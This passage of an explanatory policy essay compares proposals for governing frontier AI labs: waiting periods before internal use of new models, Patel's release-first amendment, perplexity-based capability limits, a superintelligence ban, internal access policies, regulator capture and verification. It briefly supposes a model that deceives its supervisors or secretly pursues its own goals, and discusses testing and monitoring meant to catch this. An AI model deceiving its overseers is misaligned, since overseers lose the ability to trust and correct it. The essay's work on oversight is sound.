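| Patel's amendment, if the company finds a safe way to release the model by 1 June | 30 August |
| Patel's amendment, if it never finds one | Never |

Amodei's law lets a company go ahead with a successor to its current model unless someone with authority objects, but Patel's amendment requires the company to show first that strangers can use the current model safely. Patel compares a company that keeps a dangerous model for research to an owner who won't take his pit bull to the park but leaves it at home with the baby.

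Which rule works better here depends on why the company thinks the model is dangerous. If it worries only about misuse by strangers, Patel's rule would stop useful work for little gain. If it suspects the model of deceiving its supervisors, the work should stop, as Patel's rule requires. Testers could also stop it under Amodei's law, but they would have to notice the problem and be willing to stop the company.

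Patel's rule would also be hard to write. In his example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public. A company could comply by releasing a version so limited that people learned nothing about the original from using it. The law would therefore have to define how similar the two must be.

Another difficulty with Patel's rule is that a model may be withdrawn after release. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so under the rule Anthropic could have started using Mythos for research on 7 September at the earliest. But the government's June directive took Fable offline within days. If the waiting period paused whenever a model was offline, the officials who withdrew Fable would also have decided when Anthropic could use Mythos for research.

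The rule would give companies a strong reason to finish their safeguards quickly, because their research would depend on it, but also a reason to declare a model safe too early. Rushing out a model with weak protection against misuse harms the public in a way that hiding it does not.

### Limits on capability

A waiting period delays a stronger model but doesn't limit its capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes industry-wide limits on capability. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and its CEO, Sam Altman, supports the idea.

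The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over the passage, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

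PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the perplexity score of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, while skills in mathematics and hacking emerged. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a score of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

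He wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. After that, developers would agree on the next limit. The limit would apply as soon as a model existed, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the model internal. But according to PYMNTS, he set no first limit and no date.

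The measure has problems that would matter a lot in a binding rule. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word article equally well, and −ln(p) adds up to 1,000 for both. If one splits the article into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, they score 0.77 and 0.59. Under a rule barring scores below 0.7, the second company would be in breach and the first would not. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this problem.

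Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself admits. Companies test their models on different texts, nobody knows how low the score can go, and the score doesn't correspond to any particular task. Most importantly, training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model, so a rule would have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions.

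US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Common Dreams reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

A ban is simple to understand and, if everyone obeyed it, would be the surest way to keep a company from being first to superintelligence. But a pause in development would leave companies with the models they already have. Unless lawmakers also restricted the use of unreleased models, a pause could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began.

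Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei gives no reason for the last claim, and asks whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

### What a company could do without a law

Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies rather than legislators, although they do not claim that this is the best place to intervene in the long run. They suggest several incomplete safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses:

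- Before using a model internally, the company tests whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals.
- A written policy sets out who may use the strongest systems and for what, with higher levels of access for those who need them.
- A technical team monitors internal use, and a separate board decides whether to allow it.
- Selected staff and government agencies receive a description of each system's abilities and safety measures before internal use begins.
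- The company and the government plan together for emergencies.

The access policy deals most directly with the scenario in which an executive and a few trusted colleagues have unrestricted use of a new model. But the executive may be able to change the policy or choose the board. Sending a description to a government agency helps because at least one reader would not work for the company. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer help with energy supply and security in exchange, which might persuade companies to agree before any law requires it.

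### Abuse by the holder and harm from wide access

The proposals protect against different dangers, and some that help with one do nothing about the other.

| Rule | Abuse by the holder | Harm from wide access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to the state | Officials may learn of it, but late | Little effect |
| Embedded evaluators | Someone independent can see it and raise the alarm | They can warn before release |
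| Testing with power to block | Testers can stop training or internal use | Testers can stop release |
| Waiting period | Slows only AI research | Gives defenders time, if they know about the model |
| Public use before reuse | Narrows the gap between the company and everyone else | Rewards early release |
| Common limits | Limits how strong anyone's model can be | Limits what the public could misuse |
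| Ban on superintelligence | Prevents future systems but may leave existing ones | Same |
| Internal access policy | Makes it harder for one employee to act alone | Reduces the chance of a leak |

Testing with the power to block is the best option in theory, but it depends on tests that can detect the danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argue in an essay described by Common Dreams that nobody yet knows how to reliably predict what a model might do. If they are right, testers will sometimes approve a dangerous model, and their approval will make people less careful with it.

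Officials need less knowledge to enforce a waiting period or a release requirement, because they only have to check dates. Both rules work better as a minimum for every model than as a judgement about a particular one. None of the listed proposals would force a company to license its technology to everyone, as the Bell settlement did in 1956. Leaving this out is sensible for a model that could help someone make a weapon, since nobody could take the licences back.

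### Who would control the regulators?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spent pages on making AI trustworthy and none on making officials trustworthy, although the plan would let them shut a model down. His comments appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan. Officials have in effect already chosen favourites, since the administration approved OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June without saying how it had judged them.

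Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, partly anticipated the objection. It supports giving the government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Someone still has to decide which risks are significant. Officials would have much more room for favouritism if they could extend the wait for one company than if every company faced the same fixed wait. If Congress grants the power to extend, it could require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal to a court.

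Le Pogam also fears that the big companies will write the rules. His own firm would be exempt because Amodei's law would apply only near the frontier. But a young company that caught up would have to follow rules designed around its larger rivals, which could afford far more lawyers.

Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to this worry. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company has supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, the bill was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws on AI and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice. Amodei says that getting his five principles passed will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to a bill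 containing those principles would test both Bullock's prediction and Amodei's promise.

Amodei has proposed two protections against weak federal rules. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. thezvi agrees with both. An industry that had captured the federal regulator would still have to deal with California, New York and the courts.

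### Would rivals follow the same rules?

American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so any company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason. A law would remove this disadvantage within the United States by making all the companies wait.

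A required 90-day wait would not bind companies abroad. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The wait could set American companies back by up to three months per generation of models, so their lead could disappear after two to four generations if Chinese companies did not slow down. The setback would probably be smaller, because companies could keep working with their previous models during each wait.

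Amodei would slow China by other means. According to thezvi, he supports three bills on exports of AI chips and equipment. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the United States can be more cautious. Patel's suggestion that public models refuse to do advanced AI research has a similar purpose, since rivals could otherwise use an American model to catch up while its maker was still waiting.

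The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents but not on any limits. An earlier attempt to control a technology, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, failed when the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to give something up first.

Some people doubt that even American companies would slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American in the summer that there was no chance of it because Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, never would (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). According to Parekh, Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, but the endorsement doesn't commit him to slowing down.

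### Could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but AI training runs are "far easier to conceal" and use equipment that has many other purposes, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Quartz. A company could take the lead by secretly continuing to train while others paused, so it would have a strong incentive to cheat. Anthropic concluded that companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

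Internal use is even harder to check, because it does not show up in chip purchases or electricity bills. To enforce a 90-day wait, an inspector would have to know which model wrote a given piece of research code. The company's records would normally show this, and an embedded evaluator could read them.

Even an evaluator with full access would have to decide what counts as research on making models more capable. Amodei's wait exempts safety work, which overlaps with that research. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. A company could describe much of its research as safety work without lying. The rule would be easier to enforce if evaluators approved each exempt project in advance, or if the exemption covered only testing the new model and not using it to write code for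 other models.
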